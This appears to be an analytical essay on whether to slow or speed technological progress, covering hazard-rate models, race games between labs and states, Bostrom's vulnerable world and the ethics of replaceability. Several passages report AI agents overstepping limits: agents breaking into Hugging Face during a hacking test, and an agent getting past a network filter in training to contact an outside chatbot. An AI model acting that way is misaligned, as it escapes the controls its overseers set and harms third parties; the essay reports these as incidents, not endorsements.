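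A simple example shows how much the option to wait can be worth. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Introducing it now is worth 90 − 50, or 40, on average. Suppose instead that five years of research would show whether it is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth. Society would then introduce it only if it was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 80, or 72, on average. Waiting is better as long as it reduces the benefit by less than about 56%. But if people could learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it, the research would reveal nothing and the five years would be wasted.

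*Technology Speed Limits* argues that, with hindsight, the 2023 public letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and developers had learned a lot from building them. In July 2026, the month after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The break-in weakens the paper's claim about harm but supports its claim about learning, because investigators discovered things about these agents that they would be unlikely to have found by waiting.

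*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments that wait too long to restrain AI could lose the ability to do so, even if everyone came to agree that they should. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but their number in smaller countries is growing fast. Researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model on computers in many places, which would make training harder to detect. Companies are also trying to automate AI research, and nobody knows in advance how capable a system must be to do it alone. A pause may teach people little if it comes early and be impossible to enforce if it comes late. Governments could partly avoid this dilemma by preparing early for a pause they might never use, for example by tracking where the chips are.

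### Pauses by one company and restraint by all

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several together. A company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, which he calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as its lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race, but its rivals will continue to create the risk that worried it.

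Mutual restraint may be easier to reach than it appeared in the game between two states, because an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one state rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the state values a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at 40, a shared order at 70 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, the state expects 50 from rushing and 63 from holding back, so it should hold back too. If the rival rushes, the state expects 16 from holding back and 33 from joining the race with an even chance of winning, so it should rush. Each state therefore does best by doing what the other does, and trust that the other will hold back can be enough to keep both from rushing.

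This works only if both states believe in the danger. A state that puts the risk of its own rush at 10% instead of 50% expects a payoff of 90 from winning, so it will rush whatever its rival does. Carlsmith warns that such beliefs could make the real situation worse than either game.

So far, AI companies have mostly paused alone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

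In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use in which they operate tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

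These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money, so companies can clearly refuse to release something they have built. But the decisions don't test Mechanize's rule, which allows for delay, and they did little to slow the field. A two-week pause by one company delays the most advanced AI by at most two weeks, and not at all if a rival is already ahead. In September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

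In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Employees have written about the same subject in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

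A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it can't set the industry's pace, and the US government has refused to set it. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so in terms of the two-state game it adds inspectors without a penalty. The United States and China also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The talks could help each government judge whether the other takes the danger seriously, which in Carlsmith's example determines whether either has reason to hold back.

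## How each view changes the risk to expect

More time reduces some dangers but not others, though people who want AI companies to slow down usually assume that it means less danger overall. If governments delay a risky technology by ten years, people spend those years exposed to nuclear weapons and every other existing danger, some of which the technology might have reduced.

### What a danger can depend on

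Risk researchers describe a danger by its hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Some hazard rates, such as that of an asteroid strike, depend on neither the level of technology nor its pace. The chance that natural events will end humanity is below one in 870,000 a year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. Other hazard rates depend on the level of technology. Once several states had nuclear weapons, war between them could destroy cities in any year, even if the weapons were no longer improving. Danger can also come from the speed of change, as when biologists create new viruses faster than inspectors can check the laboratories.

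Bostrom, who proposed the technological completion conjecture, distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk grows with the time people spend in a condition, while transition risk comes once, from moving to another condition. A town below a cracked dam runs a state risk every year. If engineers replace the dam, the town runs a transition risk while they divert the river. Postponing the work prolongs the state risk, and it makes the diversion safer only if the engineers use the time to prepare.

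### Two paths to the same technology

Suppose existing dangers carry a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and a dangerous technology will arrive in 50 years, or in 25 if progress doubles in speed. Its arrival brings a transition risk, which safety work can reduce. For simplicity, assume that people who get through the transition can use the technology to end the existing dangers.

Safety work may progress at the same pace however fast technology advances, because inspectors need years of training and parliaments take as long as ever to pass laws. We assume that it would then cut the transition risk to 10% by year 25 and 5% by year 50. If safety work instead speeds up with everything else, the transition risk is 5% on both the 25-year and 50-year paths.

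| | Slow path | Fast path, safety work runs by the calendar | Fast path, safety work speeds up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of exposure to existing dangers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of surviving them | 95.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Transition risk | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Total risk | 9.6% | 12.2% | 7.3% |

On the slow path, the chance of getting through both dangers is 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.95, or 90.4%, which leaves a total risk of 9.6%. The fast path is more dangerous if safety work proceeds at a fixed yearly pace and less dangerous if it speeds up too. With these numbers, the fast path is safer whenever people can cut the transition risk below about 7% by year 25.

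The ranking also depends on how dangerous the world already is. If existing dangers carried a hazard rate above about 0.22% a year, the fast path would be safer even if progress in safety work depended only on calendar time. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord attributed about ten percentage points of that to AI. The rest works out at a little under 0.1% a year, though this is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement.

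The fast path is safer only because of the assumption that the new technology ends the existing dangers. If they continued unchanged, the total risk by year 50 would be 9.6% on the fast path even with the faster safety work, the same as on the slow path. If safety work instead progressed by the calendar, the risk on the fast path would be 14.4%. Someone who wants to speed up AI to reduce other risks therefore has to explain how AI would reduce them.

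The four positions on technological progress imply different numbers for this example. If inventions arrive in a fixed order, nobody can skip the dangerous one. Protective inventions may be part of that order too, in which case faster progress would also bring them sooner. But some safety work, such as training an inspector or passing a law, is not invention and would still take as long as before.

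If progress is the sum of human work, the risk depends on who does the extra work. Progress could double in speed because twice as many people were building the dangerous technology while the safety teams stayed the same size, in which case the 12.2% column would apply. If the safety teams grew as well, the 7.3% column could apply instead.

If the competition view is right, the risk may be higher than any figure in the table. Competitors have a reason to skip tests, so a fast path could reduce the amount of safety work as well as the time available for it. If racing raised the transition risk to 20%, the total risk would be 22%.

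If technology could have taken other paths, the design that people adopt matters after the transition too. Suppose the winning design leaves a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, while a rival design would have left 0.01%. Over the following century, the first adds a risk of about 5% and the second about 1%. A chance event early in an industry's history could therefore matter as much as halving the transition risk from 10% to 5%.

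### Why faster growth might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how the speed of technological growth affects existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, society passes through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard rate.

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years without a catastrophe is 37%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 is about one in 22,000. At that constant rate, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast technology grows. But if technology advances in a way that halves the hazard rate every 100 years, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the chance that a catastrophe never happens is 87%. If technology advances twice as fast, the hazard rate halves every 50 years and the chance rises to 93%.

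Faster growth lowers total risk in this model even if the hazard rate rises before it falls, because society has to pass through the dangerous levels of technology anyway and spends fewer years at each. Stopping growth for good makes a catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

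This result holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. In one counterexample, technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve with calendar time, however fast technology advances. Faster growth can then make catastrophe certain where people would otherwise have had some chance of surviving. The fast path, when safety work keeps to the calendar, is a milder case of the same problem.

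### How a richer society buys safety

The simplest model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to make society safer, for example by banning a risky product or paying for a system to detect pandemics. They write:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume.
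- x is the share of that maximum that people actually consume. When x is 1, they sacrifice nothing for safety.
- C is consumption.
- δ is the hazard rate, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its general size.
- α measures how strongly better technology raises the hazard rate.
- β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model requires β to be larger than α, and larger than 1. (Neither letter has anything to do with the research equation.)

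If α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard rate doubles when technology doubles and people consume the whole gain. If they instead keep consumption at its old level and spend the gain on safety, x halves, and so does the hazard rate. A society that splits the gain can have both more consumption and less danger. If β were smaller than α, a society could reduce the danger only by consuming less and less, and a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero.

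The planner chooses x by weighing a little more consumption now against the chance of losing everything later. At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they could lose is worth less than it will be when they are rich. The planner therefore sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, when people are comfortable, extra consumption adds little to their lives, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rose and then fell as countries industrialised.

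Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 1.5, each doubling adds about 71% as much as the one before. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually falls each year by:

g × (β − α) × (γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

Here g is the growth rate of technology. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider such values realistic.

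In the illustration, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year, so the result doesn't depend on unusual concern for distant generations. The illustration starts in 1949 and sets the hazard rate to reach about 0.1% a year today. The rate peaks around 2049 and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year. Humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe from now on is about 65%. But a century after the planner starts spending on safety, people give up roughly 70% of what they could consume, although they are still richer than before.

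A sudden leap of ten years' progress today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year pause at today's level of technology would lower it by nearly as much, because it would add ten years at an annual risk of 0.1%. The pause would still make people safer overall if researchers could use it to cut a separate transition risk by more than about one percentage point. The model therefore supports avoiding idle delay, but gives only weak grounds for opposing a delay used to reduce that transition risk.

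Permanently slow growth does far more damage. With the same values, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. In the research equation, if the number of researchers stays constant while problems get steadily harder, technology grows only with the cube root of time. If progress is the sum of human work and these models measure roughly the same thing, humanity could survive only if research effort kept growing, through more people or more machines.

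This version takes the growth of technology as given. Aschenbrenner's preliminary version from 2019 instead divided people into workers and scientists, who produced either consumption or safety. In that model, the hazard rate rose with total consumption and fell with total safety spending. If both doubled, the hazard rate could rise or fall, depending on which had the stronger effect. If consumption's effect was much stronger and research quickly became harder, no allocation of people could prevent an eventual catastrophe. So Aschenbrenner's optimism about growth already depended on quantities that nobody has measured well.

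### When the danger comes from the change itself

So far the hazard rate has depended on the level of technology, which makes the risk a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study transition risk, where the hazard rate depends on how much technology advances in a year, and ζ measures the strength of this effect. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk, but people reach each level in half the time, so the total risk is unchanged. For example, a hundred experiments that each carry a 0.1% risk of disaster have about a 9.5% chance of causing one, whether scientists do them in ten years or a hundred. Faster progress makes each experiment more dangerous and raises the total risk if ζ is above 1, but lowers the total if ζ is below 1.

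Stopping all experiments eliminates this kind of risk. Someone who fears new discoveries more than existing arsenals could therefore prefer stopping to either slow or fast growth.

The planner's response again favours speed. When the yearly risk is higher, safety measures do more good, so the planner spends more on them. With the values above, and once the planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 5, meaning that doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by less than 32.

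That generous limit depends on protection that costs the same however many experiments it covers. Testing waste water for new viruses is an example, because the same tests can detect a leak from any laboratory in the city. But each laboratory needs its own airlocks and protective suits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates the savings from running experiments at the same time, and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous. In the December 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Faster growth reduces total risk up to that rate and increases it beyond that.

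### What the planner leaves out

Critics have questioned whether wealth would bring safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's early model, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. Consuming less would not make a recipe for a virus harmless. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model meets the criticism, and in that model the hazard rate does rise directly with technology. But it still assumes that a large enough sacrifice can bring the hazard rate as close to zero as the planner likes. If a risk of even 0.01% a year remained however much people spent, a catastrophe would eventually be certain, although it would take 10,000 years on average.

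A more serious problem is that the world has no planner. Suppose 20 equal countries each choose their own safety measures, and the hazard rate depends on their average sacrifice. Each country bears the full burden of its measures but receives a twentieth of the benefit. With the values from the illustration, the countries would start making sacrifices about 110 years later than the planner, when the hazard rate had reached about 1.6% a year. Humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 2%. With only two countries, the delay would be a little over 20 years.

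This calculation assumes that the countries never reach an agreement, which is too pessimistic, and it ignores arms races, which is too optimistic. But it shows how much the optimistic result depends on people acting together. If the competition view is right, growth makes everyone willing to pay for safety, but each country waits for the others to act. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on such risks even by ordinary standards. Their result also gives no reason to oppose regulation, because in the model growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

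Growiec and Prettner apply similar economics to an AI that can do every valuable task better than people, and reach a more cautious conclusion. They assume that such an AI would permanently take over decisions, so people could not correct it later. A planner would spend heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and would often prefer not to build the AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. They reverse this result only by assuming that wellbeing grows without limit as people get richer.

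In both papers, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, this leads a growing society to spend on safety. For Growiec and Prettner, it means that enormous wealth is not worth a substantial risk. The difference comes mainly from whether people can keep paying to reduce the danger after the technology arrives.

### Ord's question about bringing everything forward

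Even if faster progress left the chance of catastrophe unchanged, it could change how much of the future people get to enjoy. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things go at each moment. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he asks what would happen to this area if science, the economy, moral progress and everything else moved a year ahead.

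The answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. If humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, the total is 55. Moving everything ahead by a year means starting at 2.

| What ends humanity | Quality of life after the advance | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event on a fixed date, such as an asteroid strike | 2 to 11, over ten years | 65 | +10 |
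| An invention that arrives when quality reaches 10 | 2 to 10, over nine years | 54 | −1 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the highest quality. If progress itself brings the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year at today's quality. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

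Ord calls humanity's end exogenous if its date is fixed and endogenous if progress brings it forward. The terms describe the cause of that end, not the cause of technological progress. Someone who believes that progress is entirely the sum of human work could therefore still expect an exogenous end, such as an asteroid impact, while someone who believes that technology follows its own course could expect an endogenous one, in which technology destroys us.

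Ord argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it will also shorten humanity's future. He doesn't claim that progress is bad or that one kind of end is more likely. His argument doesn't favour stopping either, since a world without progress might be worse than one in which progress brings the end sooner. People who discount the future can still welcome an advance, but only because they care less about those who lose the final year. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* describes the argument as unintuitive but powerful.

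Ord's two cases leave out the possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on. If people spend one year less in a dangerous period that they will eventually leave, they reduce the chance of a catastrophe instead of just changing its date. Avoiding one year at a hazard rate of 0.1% could add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a future lasting a million years, which is worth 1,000 years on average and far outweighs the loss of one year. Ord acknowledges that the truth may lie between his two cases, and suggests modelling the hazard rate over time to find out.

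### Whether forecasters forget that people react

A forecaster who treats technology as an outside force may also take it as given that people will fail to respond to it. Stefan Schubert calls this error sleepwalk bias. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argues that people too often predict that others will walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

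Extending an early trend can greatly overstate the risk. If an annual hazard rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 27%. If people respond after 25 years, and the hazard rate then falls by 0.4% a year, the chance is 13%. In that case, a forecaster who extended the early trend would be right about the first 25 years but would estimate about twice the actual risk for the century.

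Schubert gives two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a famine" is a prediction, while "there will be a famine unless we store grain" is a warning. A prediction may frighten people into action more effectively than a warning, but if they store grain because of it, the prediction turns out false.

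Some well-known cases fit his account much better than others.

| Danger | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | Chemists explained the danger in 1974 | Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the gases responsible |
| Computer failures in 2000 | Programmers warned of them during the 1990s | Companies and governments repaired their systems in time |
| The First World War | A diplomatic crisis lasted about five weeks | Diplomats failed to prevent the war |
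| The financial crisis of 2008 | A few economists saw dangerous debts building up | Central banks acted mostly after the collapse had begun |
| COVID-19 | The SARS outbreak of 2003 showed what a new coronavirus could do | Many countries still lacked masks and tests in early 2020 |
| Climate change | Scientists were warning politicians publicly by the 1980s | Emissions from fossil fuels kept rising for decades |

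Readers of Schubert's essay raised several of the failures, and he added that sleepwalking is more likely when a disaster arrives too fast, is hard to see, or seems less urgent than other problems. It is also more likely when people are in conflict or wait for others to pay, or when the problem is technically harder than they expected. The table supports this list of conditions better than it supports a general bias. The ozone agreement succeeded when a few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. Climate change involves nearly every industry in the world, and each country gains by leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others.

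Even the successes are hard to interpret. Countries that spent little on preparing their computers for 2000, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Repairs in other countries may still have prevented a disaster there, or forecasters may have exaggerated the danger everywhere. Nobody has collected a fair sample of old warnings and checked how they turned out, so we don't know whether forecasters are too pessimistic on average.

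The timing of a response can matter more than its size. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and by 1959 the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that Americans already knew about Soviet scientific advances, but only a shock changed their sense of what those advances meant. OpenAI likewise suspended training only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Responding to shocks works well when early accidents are small, because people learn from them before a large one happens. It gives no protection against a transition that could end civilisation on the first attempt.

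People who expect ordinary reactions to be enough usually expect the danger to be gradual. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects technological determinism and presents AI as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If that is right, forecasts of an AI catastrophe probably leave out many of the steps people will take along the way. But if AI systems can improve faster than institutions respond, that meets the first of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking.

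Schubert warns against taking comfort from the bias. People can make a gloomy forecast false by acting on it, but they can also make a cheerful one false by relaxing.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 article, Bostrom suggested why even determined reactions might fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed.

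Nick Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. Stopping 99.9% of them would be a great success by the standards of ordinary crime, but eight would still set off nuclear explosions.

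Bostrom thinks three features of the present world make it vulnerable. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He adds that a black ball could cause disaster even without such people. It could be a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, or a cheap product that does slight harm each time one of billions of people uses it.

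In his argument about sleepwalk bias, Schubert expects people who see a danger coming to work hard to prevent it and often succeed. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, they may work equally hard and fail, because the kind of effort that solved earlier problems is no longer enough. Meanwhile, ordinary research keeps adding new capabilities. Most are harmless, but a dangerous one can emerge without anyone wanting it.

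Bostrom's urn describes a pure transition risk. If each ball has a 0.1% chance of being black, a thousand draws carry a 63% risk of producing at least one black ball, whether they take a decade or a century. Slower progress postpones the danger without reducing it, unless people use the time to make the world less vulnerable. Permanently giving up all new technology would prevent the danger, but Bostrom considers it unrealistic. He instead discusses much stronger policing and global governance, though he recognises that a government with such powers could become a tyranny.

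We can infer only a little from the record about how many black balls remain. None of the 1,550 or so technologies in Asterisk's tech tree has ended civilisation. If each had carried a 0.2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster would have been over 95%. But only a civilisation that survived can look back at its record, however lucky it was. And a modern biologist can do more damage with a new technique than a medieval glassblower could, so the average risk of past technologies may not apply to new ones.

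The urn is also a simplification, since people partly choose which balls to draw and some balls make others less dangerous. A cheap sensor that detected any new virus within days could turn a black ball into a grey one. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, the wealth that increases safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model would help only if people could use it to stop all or nearly all of the 8,000 people without creating a worse danger.

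## What each view advises people who plan for safety

A researcher who suspects that her project could produce one of Bostrom's black balls has to decide whether to continue. Researchers in this position often reason that if they don't build it, someone else will. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in his newsletter, Obsolete, that people inside AI laboratories also say the other builder would be less responsible.

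The strength of this argument depends on replaceability, the extent to which others would do the same work if one person or organisation did not. Someone else might do it next week or in thirty years, so a planner needs to estimate the delay.

### What one team's withdrawal changes

Suppose five teams independently try to build the same dangerous machine, and each succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a one in ten chance in any year. Together they succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average wait for the first machine is two years. If one team withdraws, the rate falls to 0.4 and the average wait rises by six months, to 2.5 years.

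That average includes the four cases in five where another team would have finished first anyway, so the withdrawal doesn't change the date. In the remaining case, the team that withdrew would have finished first, and one of the others finishes an average of 2.5 years later than it would have.

The delay also depends on what everyone else does next.

| After one team withdraws | Combined rate | Average wait | Delay |
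|---|---|---|---|
| All its staff and money move to rivals | 0.5 | 2 years | None |
| Half its staff and money move to rivals | 0.45 | 2.2 years | Under 3 months |
| Nothing moves to rivals | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| One rival also withdraws | 0.3 | 3.3 years | 16 months |
| Two rivals also withdraw | 0.2 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Three rivals also withdraw | 0.1 | 10 years | 8 years |

Each team that leaves delays the machine by more than the one before, so even a modest chance of being followed matters. A one in four chance that one rival follows raises the expected delay from 6 months to 8.5. But withdrawal could also make the machine arrive sooner, if the staff join rivals with better equipment and get more done there. And in a field of 100 small teams with the same combined rate, one withdrawal delays the machine by about a week.

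The team may argue that its rivals are less responsible. Suppose its machine would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and each rival's would carry 10%. The overall risk is 9% if all five teams work and 10% if the careful team withdraws. Withdrawing then makes people safer only if six more months of safety work would cut the rivals' risk by more than one percentage point. This can be a good reason to stay, but it relies on the team's opinion of its own carefulness. Every team has a motive to judge itself safer than average, which can't be true of all five.

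### What replaceability excuses

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay, Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Most people wouldn't accept the excuse from a killer, but anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

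Glover separates cases where one person's effect is small from cases where it is zero. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all hundred villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

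An engineer who makes a dangerous machine arrive an hour sooner has also contributed something. If the machine puts eight billion people at risk, that hour adds more than 900,000 years to their combined exposure. People easily mistake "this won't solve the problem" for "this won't help anyone", which Glover calls a size illusion, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021). For example, a donation too small to end a famine can still save someone's life.

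The principle doesn't settle the chemist's case, because his country may get the same weapons whoever takes the job. Glover therefore looks at side effects. A chemist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the next applicant might not have done. His refusal may influence colleagues, and he can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when falling confidence in a currency leads people to sell it, which lowers confidence further. Glover calls these spirals, and a series of withdrawals by AI companies could become one. But he admits that side effects don't always favour refusing, and that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might be justified in accepting.

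*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a case where replaceability is a good reason to do something else. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform could raise the lift that would save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. She should save the ten, because the other four would save the miners without her. This is true even though, if all five went to the mine, her equal share of the credit would be twenty lives. Similarly, a researcher whom others could easily replace on a well-staffed safety project may do more good on a neglected one.

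Parfit rejects this excuse for shared harm. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference. Parfit argues that both still acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If the five teams' machine is certain to cause a disaster, that group is all five teams, since any one of them would eventually build it alone.

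This reasoning fits the five teams better than it fits the chemist. All five are already working on the machine, just as both gunmen fired. The chemist and the next applicant don't do anything together, since only one of them takes the job.

Parfit also thinks people shouldn't ignore very small chances when the stakes are high or when they run the same risk many times. Suppose engineers ignored any fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. A thousand reactors, each with a thousand such faults, would then cause about one catastrophe a day.

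He adds that someone who has made the best choice available to her alone should still ask whether her group could do better, and persuade it to if she can. This duty matters especially to companies. A company that can't usefully stop alone still has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals.

Arms exporters use the same excuse as the chemist. Christensen objects in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that their sales to oppressive regimes often leave the victims worse off. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* distinguishes exporters who would sell only if the sale was unlikely to make a difference from those who would sell anyway. An AI company that would carry on even if every rival stopped isn't really relying on replaceability.

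Replaceability can therefore excuse an engineer who keeps a job she badly needs when leaving would change almost nothing. She should still count small effects, and her employer should still try to get the whole field to stop.

### The case for slowing AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, complained that many people who feared AI would not consider slowing it down. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence good enough to entrust with the world, yet they thought it too ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace wanted them to hold both plans to the same standard.

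She uses "slowing" to mean anything that reduces the general pace, moves people from risky work to other work, or halts one kind of system until its builders can show that it is safe. Most of her suggestions are undramatic. Investors could decline to fund risky research, laboratories could agree in advance on what would make them pause, and governments could restrict the supply of chips. She suspects that people wrongly treat any force, however weak, as unlimited. For example, they dismiss a halt as worthless because it can't last forever, and assume that no one can resist building dangerous AI if it is profitable.

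One objection is that if careful countries slowed down, careless ones would win. Grace answers with a game in which two sides own ten units each. Building the AI costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the rival holds back, a side loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, it loses six on average by building and all ten by holding back. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does, as in Carlsmith's example.

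The advice depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be. With Grace's payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Holding back is better, again whatever the rival does, if the chance is above 90%. She stresses that she made the numbers up. If each side lost 100 units from extinction instead of ten, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%.

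In another of her models, a team can either try to win the race or do safety work, half of which also benefits its rival. The rival does no safety work, and an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The team does best to put all its effort into safety, because even though the rival is then certain to win, the team's work gets the rival halfway to full safety. If the rival ignored that work, the team could do better by putting all its effort into winning.

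Others say that slowing AI would require an impossible worldwide agreement. Grace replies that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty, because people know it would do them no good. If building advanced AI is bad even for its builders, good information could achieve much of what a treaty would. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because governments disagree about whether building advanced AI would be bad for them.

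She also answers the worry that calls for caution would turn AI researchers against safety advocates. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%, so many researchers might welcome caution. She argues that even a delay of a year or two could be worthwhile, because safety research would continue, governments would change and public opinion could shift quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020.

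Her reply about regulators' ignorance is less convincing. She is right that people need much less understanding to slow a field than to improve it, but a badly designed rule might bind only the most careful companies, or slow safety research along with everything else.

Grace is undecided about one objection to slowing AI, which is that faster progress now might be safer. It might make progress smoother, or safety research might work best on advanced systems, in which case a company should save its delays for later. She tentatively favors slowing AI and is more confident that people should at least consider it.

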